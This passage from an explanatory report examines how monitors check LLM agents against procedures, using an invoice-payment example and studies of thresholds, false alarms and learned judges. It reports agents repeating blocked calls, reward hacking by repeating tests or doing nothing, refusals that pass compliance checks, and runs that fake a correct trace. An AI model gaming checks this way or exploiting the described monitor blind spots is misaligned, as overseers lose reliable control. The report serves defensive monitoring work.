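Compliance falls partly because a run that ends early is scored as breaking the rules about steps it never reached. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's pass rate on checks for taking the right branch fell from 65% without intervention to 21% with the soft block, probably because many runs ended before the branch. An invoice run that the monitor stops just before an unapproved payment would get a low score for the same reason, even though stopping it was the right decision.

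The agents rarely insisted on a blocked call. They repeated the identical call after 1.1% of warnings about the sequence of steps and 4.1% of warnings about arguments. More than three quarters of these warnings went to one model, Gemma-4-26B, so the rates are weak evidence about the other models. For payments, even 1.1% is too high, because the repeated call goes through. If a monitor blocked 1,000 unapproved payments and the agent insisted at that rate, 11 would still be made.

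For a mandatory rule, the agent shouldn't be able to override the block. The monitor could keep refusing the payment but let the run continue, so the agent can still ask for approval. Neither setting in the experiment tested this combination.

### Stopping halfway through a payment

*AgentLTL* acknowledges that outside a benchmark, stopping an agent can itself cause harm by leaving a transaction half finished. Whether it is safe to stop the invoice agent depends on which step it has reached.

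| Point in the run | What a sudden stop leaves behind | Safer response |
|---|---|---|
| Before the payment | An unpaid invoice | Block the payment and ask a person |
| The agent has sent the payment but the bank hasn't answered | A payment that may or may not have gone through | Block a second payment and look up the first one at the bank |
| After the payment, before the log entry | A paid invoice that the ledger shows as unpaid | Block further payments but allow the log entry |

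In the last case, a hard stop would turn an ordinary run into one with no log and risk a second payment. The rule that triggers the stop could be unrelated to logging or payment, such as a limit on tool calls. Whoever writes a blocking rule should therefore list the steps the agent may still take after the block.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* documents a system that reviews agents' reasoning and actions. The review runs separately from the agent's work, so an action may be complete before the system identifies a problem, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo it. OpenAI tells developers to keep the records of the tool calls and have a person compare what the agent did, including any changes it has already made, with the intended task. It also tells them not to retry the blocked work automatically.

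The system also has no general way to resume a conversation it has stopped. If the stop comes between the payment and the log entry, the agent can't go back and finish, so a clerk or another program has to write the entry. An alert that marks a request as paused shows only that the system registered a block. The agent may still be working, so the company should check the bank and the ledger before assuming that nothing more happened.

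A late review can still find problems that no written rule covers, but it can't guarantee that approval comes before payment. OpenAI recommends keeping human approval for consequential actions. For invoices, the check belongs in the payment tool, which can block any payment that lacks a valid approval.

### Training an agent on the score

A company could also use the compliance score to train the agent, so that the monitor has less to catch. *AgentLTL* tried this with a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The model made 16 attempts at each of 300 short tasks, and training reinforced the behaviour in the attempts that earned the highest reward. Half the reward came from compliance, a quarter from the correct answer and a quarter from closeness to a reference run.

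| Full benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Correct answers | 13% | 57% |
| Tool calls per run | 50.5 | 9.1 |

The improvement carried over to procedures outside the training set. On short versions of two such procedures, correct answers rose from 8% to 46%. With tool names the model had never seen, they rose from 23% to 62%. The model must therefore have learned more than a fixed list of calls.

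The drop in tool calls is harder to interpret. Before training, the model often repeated tool calls without making progress, so most of the calls it dropped were probably useless. But correct runs need roughly 3 to 10 calls at the easiest of the five levels, 20 to 45 at the fourth and up to 50 at the hardest. Since the trained model averaged 9.1 calls, it seems to have still ended some of the longer procedures too early.

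Rewarding compliance alone would have been risky, because an agent can satisfy many rules by doing very little. For example, an invoice agent that never pays anything will never break a rule against paying without approval. *AgentLTL* includes the other two parts of the reward partly for this reason. In its test on a small procedure with nested loops, the untrained model scored 0.96 for compliance with very short runs that never carried out the loops. After training, it attempted the loops but made mistakes, and its score fell to 0.56 even though it was now trying to follow the procedure. The test had only seven runs.

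Refusals can have the same effect. In the experiment with questions about software projects, stricter instructions raised the share of Gemma-4-31B's answers that passed the source-code reading rule from 2% to 13%. About three quarters of the passing answers were wrong, and most of the additional passes were refusals, which can't break the rule because they don't name anything.

An agent can also do too much. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) trained coding agents with rewards for completing each stage of a workflow, and a language model judged some of the stages. If a stage required the agent to repeatedly fix a fault and retest, as one might, the agent could satisfy the judge by running the same test several times without fixing anything.

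To discourage this, Wang and colleagues added a penalty for patterns such as repeated or empty commands. It works like a mandatory rule, because a step that triggers it gets a reward of −1 or lower, even in a successful run. They tested the penalty's effect on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of real software faults. The untrained model solved 44.0% of them, the model trained without the penalty solved 49.4%, and the model trained with it solved 56.0%. Repeated commands rose to 66.8% above the untrained model's level when the model was trained without the penalty, and almost disappeared when it was trained with it.

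That result covers only the tricks on the list. An invoice agent trained on its compliance score might open the supplier's file without comparing the account numbers, or send the manager such a vague request that approval becomes a formality. The trace would still be R M B A P L, and the score would be perfect. The company therefore needs some checks that are not used in training, such as test invoices with forged bank details. If the agent's compliance score rises but it catches no more forgeries than before, it has learned to produce the right record without doing the work.

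## Choosing the threshold and counting its errors

A monitor needs a threshold if it computes a distance or adds up graded penalties, but a mandatory rule doesn't need one. A stricter threshold catches more harmful runs but also flags more acceptable ones. To choose a threshold, a company collects acceptable and harmful runs and plots the scores of both. It then weights each kind of error by how serious it is, picks the threshold with the lowest weighted total of errors, and tests it on fresh runs. It has to repeat this work when the agent, the tools or the procedure changes.

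The miss rate is the share of harmful runs that the monitor doesn't flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of acceptable runs that it flags.

### Collecting the runs

Someone who knows the procedure should decide which runs are acceptable, because a run can succeed and still break the procedure. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked simulated customer-service runs against five rules about tool use and found violations in 21 of the 265 runs that the benchmark counted as successful. If a company treated all 265 as acceptable, about 8% of its acceptable examples would contain a violation, and a threshold set to pass them would pass the same violations later.

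Harmful runs are harder to find. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check that decides whether a coding agent's next action may go ahead. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees but had only 52 real dangerous actions, so it added 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company. The check missed 17% of the real dangerous actions and 5.7% of the synthetic ones. The two sets contain different kinds of harm, which may explain some of the gap, but a company that tested only on synthetic cases could easily underestimate its miss rate. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

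The builder of an invoice monitor can make harmful runs by editing good ones, for example by deleting the approval, moving the payment before it, repeating the payment, or changing the account number after the bank check. Each version should contain only one change, since several changes at once are easier to detect. The acceptable set should also include harmless swaps, retries and electricity bills, or the measured false alarm rate will be too low.

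### Plotting the scores

If the two sets of scores don't overlap, any threshold in the gap works, but they often do overlap. *Control-flow anomaly detection by process mining-based feature extraction and dimensionality reduction* (2025) reports that fitness values in its case study were distributed so inconsistently that a fitness threshold was ineffective.

Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, examined 510 alarms from four combinations of monitor and data set. Between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms were on safe runs, and true and false alarms had such similar scores that no threshold could separate them.

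In that case, moving the threshold won't help, and the company needs a better score. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared two scores for spotting wrong answers to mathematics problems. At a false alarm rate of around 30%, a score from a separate checking model caught more than 90% of the wrong answers, while the answering model's own confidence caught about half. Plain edit distance has the same weakness for invoices, because it puts the run with no approval closer to the approved list than the run with the harmless swap.

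### Thresholds tested on altered workflows

*WorkflowPerturb* is the largest test of such scores described here so far. It grew out of more than two years of running a system in which language models turn troubleshooting guides into workflows. An engineer approves each workflow, so when a model regenerates one, someone has to decide whether the new version still does the same job.

The test starts from 4,973 approved workflows with a median of six steps, the same length as the invoice procedure. Most describe household or other everyday tasks. Language models altered each workflow in three ways: deleting steps, merging steps, or rewording the descriptions without changing their meaning. They made each kind of change to 10%, 30% and 50% of the steps, which produced 44,757 altered versions.

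Seven measures then compared each version with its original. Graph F1 measures how well the steps and their connections match, and Chain F1 measures how well the steps match in order. BLEU and GLEU count shared words and phrases, and BERTScore compares the meaning of the descriptions. Kendall's tau compares order, and the seventh measure is a grade from GPT-4o. The table gives the average scores at 10%, 30% and 50%.

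| Measure | Deleted steps | Merged steps | Reworded steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph F1 | 0.90, 0.76, 0.61 | 0.86, 0.66, 0.45 | 0.97, 0.91, 0.85 |
| Chain F1 | 0.90, 0.76, 0.61 | 0.86, 0.66, 0.44 | 0.96, 0.91, 0.85 |
| BLEU | 0.79, 0.52, 0.29 | 0.87, 0.71, 0.51 | 0.85, 0.66, 0.50 |
| GLEU | 0.80, 0.58, 0.42 | 0.86, 0.70, 0.53 | 0.86, 0.67, 0.52 |
| BERTScore | 0.81, 0.68, 0.72 | 0.41, 0.36, 0.32 | 0.94, 0.86, 0.79 |
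| Kendall's tau | 0.81, 0.61, 0.44 | 0.74, 0.46, 0.17 | 1.00, 0.99, 0.99 |
| GPT-4o's grade | 0.64, 0.36, 0.32 | 0.65, 0.41, 0.37 | 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 |

Graph F1, Chain F1 and tau fall steadily as steps are deleted or merged. Rewording hardly changes tau and changes the two F1 scores a little. BLEU and GLEU fall with every kind of change, so a low score doesn't show whether a step is missing or only reworded. GPT-4o's scores don't change with rewording, as they shouldn't, but they are almost the same whether 30% or 50% of steps are deleted. BERTScore is higher at 50% than at 30%, because it compares steps from the first onward and stops when the shorter workflow ends. Deletions displace those early steps the least.

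(In the invoice runs, tau ignored the missing approval. The formula in *WorkflowPerturb* also counts only matched steps, yet the published scores fall when steps are deleted, so the program presumably penalises missing steps in some other way.)

The suggested thresholds are 0.75 on Graph or Chain F1 for deleted steps, 0.65 on tau for merged steps, and 0.70 on BLEU or GLEU for changed descriptions. This table shows the percentage of individual versions that score below each threshold.

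| Change to the workflow | Graph/Chain F1 below 0.75 | Kendall's tau below 0.65 | BLEU/GLEU below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of steps deleted | 2.9 | 4.3 | 13.5 |
| 30% of steps deleted | 58.4 | 70.5 | 92.2 |
| 50% of steps deleted | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.6 |
| 10% of steps merged | 15.0 | 21.0 | 6.5 |
| 30% of steps merged | 77.9 | 89.7 | 40.5 |
| 50% of steps merged | 99.9 | 100.0 | 83.0 |
| 10% of steps reworded | 1.6 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
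| 30% of steps reworded | 9.8 | 1.4 | 58.8 |
| 50% of steps reworded | 21.5 | 1.7 | 91.8 |

The F1 threshold fails to flag 41.6% of the versions with 30% of their steps deleted. It also flags 21.5% of the versions with half their steps reworded, although no steps are missing. (The appendix text gives the second figure as 20.8%, but its table and the main text give 21.5%.) The misses occur because 0.75 is almost exactly the average score for a 30% deletion, so many of these versions score above it. The false alarms occur mostly because the program matches steps by the similarity of their descriptions and fails to recognise a heavily reworded one.

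*WorkflowPerturb* recommends F1 for deleted steps because it shows where steps were lost. It rejects BLEU and GLEU for this purpose because they react to all three kinds of change. But a monitor that only has to raise an alarm would do better with tau, which catches more of the 30% deletions and flags far fewer rewordings.

Neither threshold would protect the invoice payments. In a six-step workflow, a 10% deletion means one missing step, as happens when the agent skips approval. The thresholds are meant to let versions with a 10% deletion pass, and the F1 threshold flags only 2.9% of them.

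This test measures severity as the share of steps changed, so deleting a log entry counts the same as deleting an approval. It has no versions with reordered or repeated steps, so it doesn't cover errors such as paying too early or paying twice. The workflows are written plans that nobody ran, and only 13 have 20 or more steps. Rewording is a problem mainly for monitors that compare descriptions, since a tool call normally keeps the same name.

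### Why most alarms can be false

Error rates alone don't tell a company how many alarms will be real, because that also depends on how common harmful runs are. As an illustration, suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs and 20 are harmful. The monitor has the F1 threshold's miss rate of 41.6% and its highest false alarm rate on rewordings, 21.5%:

- True alarms: 20 × 58.4% = about 12
- False alarms: 980 × 21.5% = about 211

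Only about one alarm in 19 is real, and the monitor misses 8 of the 20 harmful runs. With the same error rates, 73% of the alarms would be real if half the runs were harmful, as in a balanced test set. A company therefore can't expect the share of real alarms in a test to hold in use.

Even 2% may overstate the share of harmful runs for some agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its own coding runs over five months and got about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate internal tests. No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest severity. The moderate alerts amount to at most one in 10,000 runs, although the monitor may have missed some cases. If one run in 10,000 were harmful, the F1 threshold would produce about 3,700 false alarms for every true one.

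### Requiring two measures to agree

A monitor can reduce false alarms by requiring two measures to cross their thresholds before it raises an alarm. *WorkflowPerturb* suggests this but doesn't publish the resulting error rates, though its table sets limits on them. Requiring both F1 and tau would flag at most 1.7% of the heavy rewordings, since tau alone flags no more than that. It would catch between 28.9% and 58.4% of the 30% deletions, depending on how many both measures catch.

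| Alarm when | Harmful runs flagged, of 20 | Acceptable runs flagged, of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| F1 is too low | 12 | 211 |
| Tau is too low | 14 | 17 |
| Both are too low | 6 to 12 | 0 to 17 |
| Either is too low | 14 to 20 | 211 to 227 |

Requiring F1 and tau to agree before raising an alarm removes at least 194 of F1's 211 false alarms. But tau alone raises about as few false alarms as the combined rule and catches more harmful runs, so the improvement comes mainly from adding tau, the better measure. This is a reason to check each measure alone before combining them.

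Anthropic's check for coding agents uses a more deliberate version of this. A fast first stage leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about only the actions the first one flags. Anthropic reports that the second stage cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the miss rate on the 52 real dangerous actions from 6.6% to 17%. It dismissed 95% of the false alarms and about 11% of the true ones. If 20 of 1,000 actions were dangerous, the first stage alone would raise about 19 true alarms and 83 false ones, while the two stages together would raise about 17 true alarms and 4 false ones.

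### Pricing the errors

Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on what each error costs. Suppose a clerk needs $5 worth of time to review an alarm and each harmful run that gets through costs the company $50 on average, the earlier estimate for an unapproved payment of $5,000. For payments ten times as large, a miss costs $500. The totals for the 1,000 runs, assuming that a review always prevents the loss, are roughly these:

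| Alarm when | Total cost if a miss costs $50 | Total cost if a miss costs $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| F1 is too low | $1,530 | $5,270 |
| Tau is too low | $450 | $3,100 |
| Both are too low | $470 to $820 | $4,220 to $7,220 |
| Either is too low | $1,150 to $1,500 | $1,150 to $4,160 |

With the smaller payments, the F1 threshold costs more than having no monitor. An alarm is worth reviewing only if the chance that the run is harmful, multiplied by the loss, exceeds the cost of the review. That chance must be above 10% with the smaller payments, but only about 5% of the F1 alarms come from harmful runs. With the larger payments, it only has to be above 1%, so the same alarms are worth reviewing, and it might also be worth raising an alarm when either measure is too low.

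To choose a threshold, the company can do this calculation for each candidate on its own collected runs, weighting the two sets to match how common harm is in practice. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019) did something similar for business processes, with a cost for intervening, a benefit for preventing a bad outcome and a cost for making up for an unnecessary intervention. On real records, tuning the threshold to these costs worked significantly better than raising an alarm at a fixed probability of a bad outcome. The method assumes that every alarm leads to an intervention, but if a clerk can review 50 alarms a day and the monitor raises 80, the other 30 go unreviewed and prevent no harm.

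### Fixing a false alarm rate instead

A company that can't put a price on a miss can decide how many false alarms it will accept. Taking the lowest threshold that met the target on past runs would be slightly too optimistic, so Schirmer and colleagues use a correction that amounts to this for *n* acceptable runs:

(false alarms + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ target rate

With 200 acceptable runs and a target of 5% false alarms, the company picks the strictest threshold that flags no more than nine of them. It needs at least 19 runs to meet a 5% target and at least 99 to meet a 1% target. The same approach works for misses, so a handful of harmful examples is too few to meet a low target for the miss rate.

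The guarantee holds only on average over many possible collections of runs, so the false alarm rate from one company's threshold may still exceed the target. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that holds with a chosen level of confidence. In the simplest case, where the threshold flags none of the collected runs, the company needs 59 runs to be 95% sure that the false alarm rate is below 5%.

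If a threshold is chosen to fix one error rate, the other depends on how well the monitor's score separates failing runs from successful ones. In the *PrefixGuard* tests, Huang and colleagues set every threshold for a 10% false alarm rate, and the monitor caught 93.0% of the failing runs on one benchmark but only 56.1% on another.

### Testing on fresh runs

A threshold usually performs better on the runs used to choose it than on new ones. *PrefixGuard* therefore used 70% of its runs for training, 10% for setting thresholds, 10% for choosing between versions of the monitor, and the last 10% only for the final test.

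Using an outside tester makes it harder to accidentally tune a check to the attacks used to test it. Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attack its check for coding agents. Anthropic strengthened the check against the attacks it was shown, then had Apollo test it again on attacks Anthropic never saw. The check caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that 7% isn't the miss rate on real work, because these attacks were built to defeat the check.

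The test should also count errors in the unit that the company cares about. Anthropic's false alarm rate of 0.4% is per action. If false alarms were independent, a run with 50 checked actions would have an 18% chance of at least one. *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for agents that plan machine maintenance, had a related problem. When its threshold was calibrated on separate stretches of data, it escalated more healthy stretches than its target of 5%, because in use its earlier decisions affect which data it uses for later comparisons. Calibrating on each machine's whole history brought the rate below the target.

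### A threshold that reverses a finding

The choice of threshold can also change which of two agents, or two ways of running one, seems to follow the procedure better. Schabert and Peters found that giving the agent one step of the procedure at a time raised the share of runs that used at least half of the expected tools. The share also rose at other thresholds from 30% to 70% of the tools, but when they required every expected tool, it fell for two of the four models.

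| Model and delivery | At least half the tools | Every tool | At least half, but not all |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5, whole procedure | 92% | 87% | 5% |
| GLM 5, one step at a time | 99% | 84% | 15% |
| Kimi K2.5, whole procedure | 95% | 89% | 6% |
| Kimi K2.5, one step at a time | 99% | 83% | 16% |

The last column, derived from the other two, explains the reversal. With stepwise delivery, fewer runs skipped most of the work, but more runs left out a tool or two. Which failure is worse depends on which tools are missing. For an invoice, a single missing call could be the approval, and a run that left out the approval, the bank check and the log entry would still pass a threshold of half.

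The stricter result is less certain than it looks, because the benchmark doesn't list which tools each task requires. Schabert and Peters worked out the list from correct runs, using either whole-procedure or stepwise delivery, and whichever method they used, the other looked worse by a similar margin. A company with a written list of required steps avoids this problem, but it should still compare agents at several thresholds before deciding that one is more compliant.

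### Different procedures and later changes

Agents deviate more often in some procedures than in others, so a threshold that suits one may not suit another. Wang, Zheng and Wei (2026) tested this in *COVENANT* with an agent running on GLM-5.1. Every run followed the instructions completely when one step of a workflow needed 3 tool calls, but only 66.7% did when it needed 27, although the rate didn't fall steadily in between. Branches had a larger effect. The agent took the right path through two successive branch points in 80% of runs, but through ten in only 25%. If it had the same chance of a wrong turn at each branch, about 11%, the rate at ten would be 33%, fairly close to the observed 25%.

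Those tests used one agent and only 20 or 30 cases at each level. The main experiment ran 25 combinations of agent and model on 120 tasks. A language model judged why runs had failed. It classified 34.5% of all runs on airline tasks as failures caused by a departure from the workflow, and 95% of all runs on tasks where one tool works only after another has changed a setting or some other state. The COVENANT system turns written instructions into a graph and makes the agent follow it one node at a time. It cut the rate on those tasks from 95% to 32%, but the airline rate rose to 40%, partly because the graph lacked an instruction to repeat a cancellation for every booking that qualified.

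A monitor that allows a fixed number of deviations will raise more alarms on long procedures. One that divides its score by the procedure's length will raise fewer, because each deviation lowers the score less. Setting a separate threshold for each procedure avoids both problems, but each threshold needs its own collection of runs. If the agent carries out a procedure only twice a month, the company may never have enough runs, and would do better to rely on mandatory rules and have a person read every run.

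Changing the model can invalidate a threshold even if the procedure stays the same. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) calibrated a monitor on healthy runs by one small model, Qwen2.5 7B, and applied it to another, Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks and tools. The monitor raised false alarms on 75% of the second model's healthy runs, and its AUC for distinguishing failed runs from healthy ones was 0.527, barely better than chance. Recalibrating it on the second model's own runs raised the AUC to 0.885.

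A monitor can also keep ranking runs fairly well after its threshold has stopped working. On another project's recordings, Dubey's monitor had an AUC of 0.745 but caught only 4.8% of the failures at its threshold, partly because most of the failed runs ended within three steps of going wrong. After changing models, a company should therefore recount the misses and false alarms at the threshold it uses. Until it has enough new runs to do that, a person can review a sample of the runs that raise no alarm as well as those that do.

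## Monitors that learn what a normal run looks like

The mapping from tool calls to steps ignores the invoice agent's email searches because they change nothing. If the agent searches for the manager's password, its steps are still R M B A P L, and a monitor that compares steps with the procedure finds no deviation. A learned monitor, which uses a trained model to judge runs, might flag the search because no earlier run contained one like it. It could also flag a harmless search for the same reason.

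### Three designs

A model of normal runs learns only from good runs and flags anything it predicts or reconstructs poorly. A classifier learns from good and bad runs that someone has labelled. A language model can also act as a judge, usually without extra training, by reading the trace and following written instructions to reach a verdict.

| Design | What it needs | What a reviewer gets |
|---|---|---|
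| Model of normal runs | Good runs, from about a hundred to several thousand | A score for the run, or one for each step |
| Trained classifier | Thousands of labelled runs, good and bad | The kind of deviation, and sometimes the step |
| Language model as judge | A clear written procedure, and some labelled runs to test it on | A written reason, which may be wrong |

### Rebuilding a run from a summary

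*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) models normal runs with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. The network is trained only on good runs, so a run that it rebuilds badly is suspicious. It is fast enough to check an agent while the agent works.

A small language model first turns each step into 384 numbers that represent its meaning. A second network reads the steps in order and compresses them into a summary of 128 numbers, from which a third tries to recover every step. A separate network turns the user's task into another 128 numbers, so the program can measure how far the run is from the task. Training minimises

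contrastive loss + 0.5 × reconstruction loss

The reconstruction loss is the average squared difference between the original steps and the rebuilt ones. The contrastive loss compares a task's own run with a run from some other task:

max(0, distance to own run − distance to other run + 1)

The contrastive loss reaches zero once the task's own run is closer to the task than a mismatched run is, by at least 1. This loss is meant to catch runs that make sense but do the wrong job, such as flawlessly resetting an employee's password when the task was to pay an invoice. In validation tests, F1 was 0.82 with the contrastive loss alone, 0.75 with the reconstruction loss alone and 0.92 with both. Simpler detectors that averaged all the steps into one list of numbers scored at most 0.69, because averaging hides a single strange step.

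Advani trained the model on 5,752 good runs and tested it on 1,000 others, along with 836 into which GPT-5 had inserted one to three steps that didn't belong. In one example, an agent dealing with roaming charges also checks the maintenance schedule for phone towers. The model's F1 was 0.88 on runs written as plain-language commands and 0.94 on runs written as tool calls. Checking a run took 32 milliseconds on a graphics processor, compared with 557 to 735 milliseconds for language models used as judges over the internet. The best of those judges, Gemini Flash 1.5, had a slightly higher overall F1, at 0.95 compared with 0.92 for Advani's model.

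F1 fell from 0.96 on runs of two to five steps to 0.87 on runs of 11 or more, because the summary has 128 numbers however long the run is. The ordinary invoice run has ten tool calls, so it is close to the group with the lower score.

The test also doesn't show whether the model would detect a missing approval. An inserted step gives the network something unfamiliar to rebuild, but when the agent skips A, every remaining step is familiar, and the network may rebuild R M B P L well. A company would have to test this by deleting steps from good runs.

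Advani also tried the model on two outside collections, where it flagged 86% of 3,802 runs from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 failures by teams of agents. Neither collection contains a normal run, so these results give no false alarm rate, and a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100% on both.

The test with inserted steps does allow an estimate. Precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.94, and recall, the share of bad runs flagged, was 0.91:

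- Bad runs flagged: 0.91 × 836 = about 761
- All alarms: 761 / 0.94 = about 809
- False alarms: 809 − 761 = 48, or nearly 5% of the 1,000 good runs

If 1% of a company's runs are bad, 10,000 runs contain 100 bad ones. The monitor flags 91 of those and about 480 of the 9,900 good ones, so only about one alarm in six or seven is real. Gemini Flash 1.5 would do no better, because its published precision and recall imply a false alarm rate of about 6%.

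### Scoring each step

In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) score every step of a run, whereas a single score for the whole run leaves the reviewer to find what went wrong. Their model learns how a language model's internal representation of the work changes over a successful run, then measures how far each step of a failed run departs from that pattern. They needed only 103 successful runs, a fifth of which they kept back to set the threshold.

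Yeh and colleagues set the threshold to flag 20% of the steps in successful runs. If the flags were independent, a successful six-step run would have a 74% chance of at least one. This threshold would therefore make a poor alarm, but the method is useful for finding the bad step in a run that has already failed, which is what they designed it for.

On 88 failed runs, the new method's F1 for finding the bad steps was 0.435, compared with 0.181 for GPT-5, which did worse than picking one step at random (0.255). Isolation forest, an older method that looks at each step separately, scored 0.411, so most of the advantage over GPT-5 can be achieved without modelling how a run unfolds. The new method took 7 milliseconds per run, or about a second when a separate model had to produce the representations, while GPT-5 took 40 seconds.

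### Training on labelled deviations

A classifier needs many bad runs to learn from, and companies rarely have enough real ones. For *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made bad runs by altering good ones. They started with 37,625 example runs in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web browsing and simulated physical tasks, and kept the 34,436 that passed a model's check of their reasoning. They then put a mistake in one step of each run and had a language model continue from there, so that the rest of the run would be consistent with the mistake. Since they knew which step they had changed, they didn't have to label the runs separately.

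The changes produced three kinds of anomaly in roughly equal numbers:

- **Task failure:** the agent reasons wrongly or makes a wrong tool call.
- **Inefficiency:** the agent adds a loop or detour that doesn't affect the result.
- **Unwarranted continuation:** the agent carries on when the task is impossible or already finished.

This worked for 31,742 runs. The TrajBench data set pairs each of them with its original, for a total of 63,484 traces. People who reviewed 500 of the traces agreed with the labeled type of anomaly in 96.2% of cases and with its labeled location in 94.5%.

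Liu and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to report whether a run was anomalous and where it first went wrong. They compared the trained model, TrajAD, with general models that had no such training. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Error located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrajAD | 82.9 | 82.5 | 81.8 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.1 | 69.0 | 70.4 | 5.5 |
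| Qwen3-8B | 76.2 | 69.6 | 67.9 | 5.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 68.6 | 64.7 | 64.2 | 9.1 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 67.8 | 28.5 | 30.7 | 3.3 |

To score in the last column, a model must give both the right step number and a description resembling the real error. If only the step number were required, models could score around 70% by guessing.

Liu and colleagues conclude that general models can't locate errors whatever their size, but the largest model they tested has eight billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have. Their results do show that training improves a small model considerably. But if the published precision and recall refer to the anomalous runs, TrajAD's false alarm rate is about 17%. If 1% of runs were anomalous, only about one alarm in 21 would be real.

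The classifier performed fairly well on unfamiliar tasks. With the simulated physical tasks left out of its training data, its F1 on those tasks was 83.1%, compared with 83.8% when they were included. But it located only 38.3% of the errors, down from 52.5%. A company that adds a new procedure might therefore still get useful alarms but less help locating the errors.

Liu and colleagues call a run inefficient if a shorter one would reach the same result, which is a problem for approved procedures. R M B P L pays the supplier the same amount as R M B A P L, so by this definition the approved run is anomalous because it includes the approval. Many procedures deliberately include steps that usually change nothing, such as a second signature or a phone call. The training examples of inefficiency were loops and detours, so TrajAD might accept an ordinary approval, but it could easily mistake a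 second bank check before a large payment for a loop.

None of the three categories covers an agent that skips a safeguard but still gets the right result. A company that wants a classifier for invoices should therefore make its own examples, including deleted approvals among the bad runs and deliberate double checks among the good ones.

### Alarms with the wrong reason

Some of the same researchers later studied naturally occurring mistakes. *OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 31,264 runs by agents built on six language models. A language model labelled the runs, and its labels matched the final human verdict on 93.3% of a sample of 300. The researchers then trained a classifier based on Gemma 3 12B. In a test on 2,646 runs, it flagged 81% of the anomalous runs and 7% of the normal ones, but its accuracy varied a great deal with the kind of mistake.

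| Mistake | Runs in the test | Flagged | Flagged with the right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing on after signs that the agent lacks a needed ability | 202 | 188 | 179 |
| Changing something before resolving an ambiguity | 134 | 97 | 84 |
| Committing to something on weak evidence | 33 | 17 | 5 |
| Writing to an outside system before checking | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Ignoring an error and taking a riskier action | 10 | 8 | 0 |

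Of these, writing to an outside system before checking is the most similar to paying before approval. The classifier flagged eight of the 12 cases but mislabeled all eight, usually as ambiguities the agent had left unresolved. A reviewer who found no ambiguity in the invoice might then dismiss a correct alarm. Classifiers have few examples of rare mistakes to learn from, and some of those mistakes are among the most damaging.

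### Language models as judges

A judge needs no training examples, but its instructions must define what counts as a deviation. *OpenClawBench* measured how much this matters by giving several models the same 300 runs, first with a minimal instruction and then with a full guide to the five kinds of mistake. Two people had labelled the runs independently, and 25 were anomalous according to the final labels. The numbers below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

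| Judge | Anomalous runs flagged, of 25: no guide, guide | Normal runs flagged, of 275: no guide, guide |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21, 22 | 101, 32 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 18, 25 | 76, 21 |
| Kimi-K3 | 15, 20 | 47, 22 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15, 21 | 27, 10 |

The guide cut GPT-5.4's false alarms by two thirds without reducing the number of anomalous runs it caught. With only the guide, Gemma 4 31B did better than the specially trained classifier, which flagged 21 of the 25 anomalous runs and 26 normal ones. With so few anomalous runs, the ranking of the judges could easily change in another sample, but the guide reduced false alarms for all four. Writing clearer instructions is also much cheaper than labelling thousands of runs, so a company should try it before training a classifier.

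*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge on work closer to paying invoices. Agents handled simulated customer requests in regulated fields such as banking and insurance, where they had to give customers certain notices and get their consent. Fixed rules checked the order of steps and whether the agent used only the tools it was allowed to use, while GPT-5.6 Sol judged what the agent had said against a checklist.

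In 466 of 840 runs, the agent reached the right result but failed the procedure. The judge rejected 329 of these runs that the rules passed, the rules rejected 38 that the judge passed, and both rejected 99. Using only the judge would have missed 8% of the failures, and using only the rules would have missed 71%. The rules missed so many partly because the researchers gave the judge every requirement that depended on wording.

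In one insurance run, a fixed rule flagged that the agent had never checked whether the person reporting the loss was authorized to do so. The judge found that the agent had given the required notices for a first draft of the claim but hadn't properly carried them over when it corrected the draft. A simple rule requiring notices before submission would have allowed this, much as Precedence(A, P) allows a payment whose amount changed after approval.

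On 120 runs that an expert had also reviewed, the judge missed 10 of 93 failures (11%) and rejected 4 of 27 acceptable runs (15%). Yu and colleagues had used those runs to refine the judge, so it may do worse on new ones. Replacing the judge with GPT-6 Astra raised the number of runs rated fully successful for one agent, GLM-5.1, from 26 to 34 of 120, even though the recordings were the same.

Hand checks of other judges have shown similar accuracy. Cao and colleagues reviewed 150 randomly chosen judgments about customer-service agents and found 89.3% correct.

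A high rate of agreement between two monitors can mean very little if both reject most runs. For questions about software projects, *AgentLTL* compared a judge that read the whole trace with an explicit rule that the agent must have read source code supporting everything it named. The two agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 runs. But the rule accepted only 20.9% of the answers and the judge 6.4%, and at those rates they would agree on about 75% of runs by chance.

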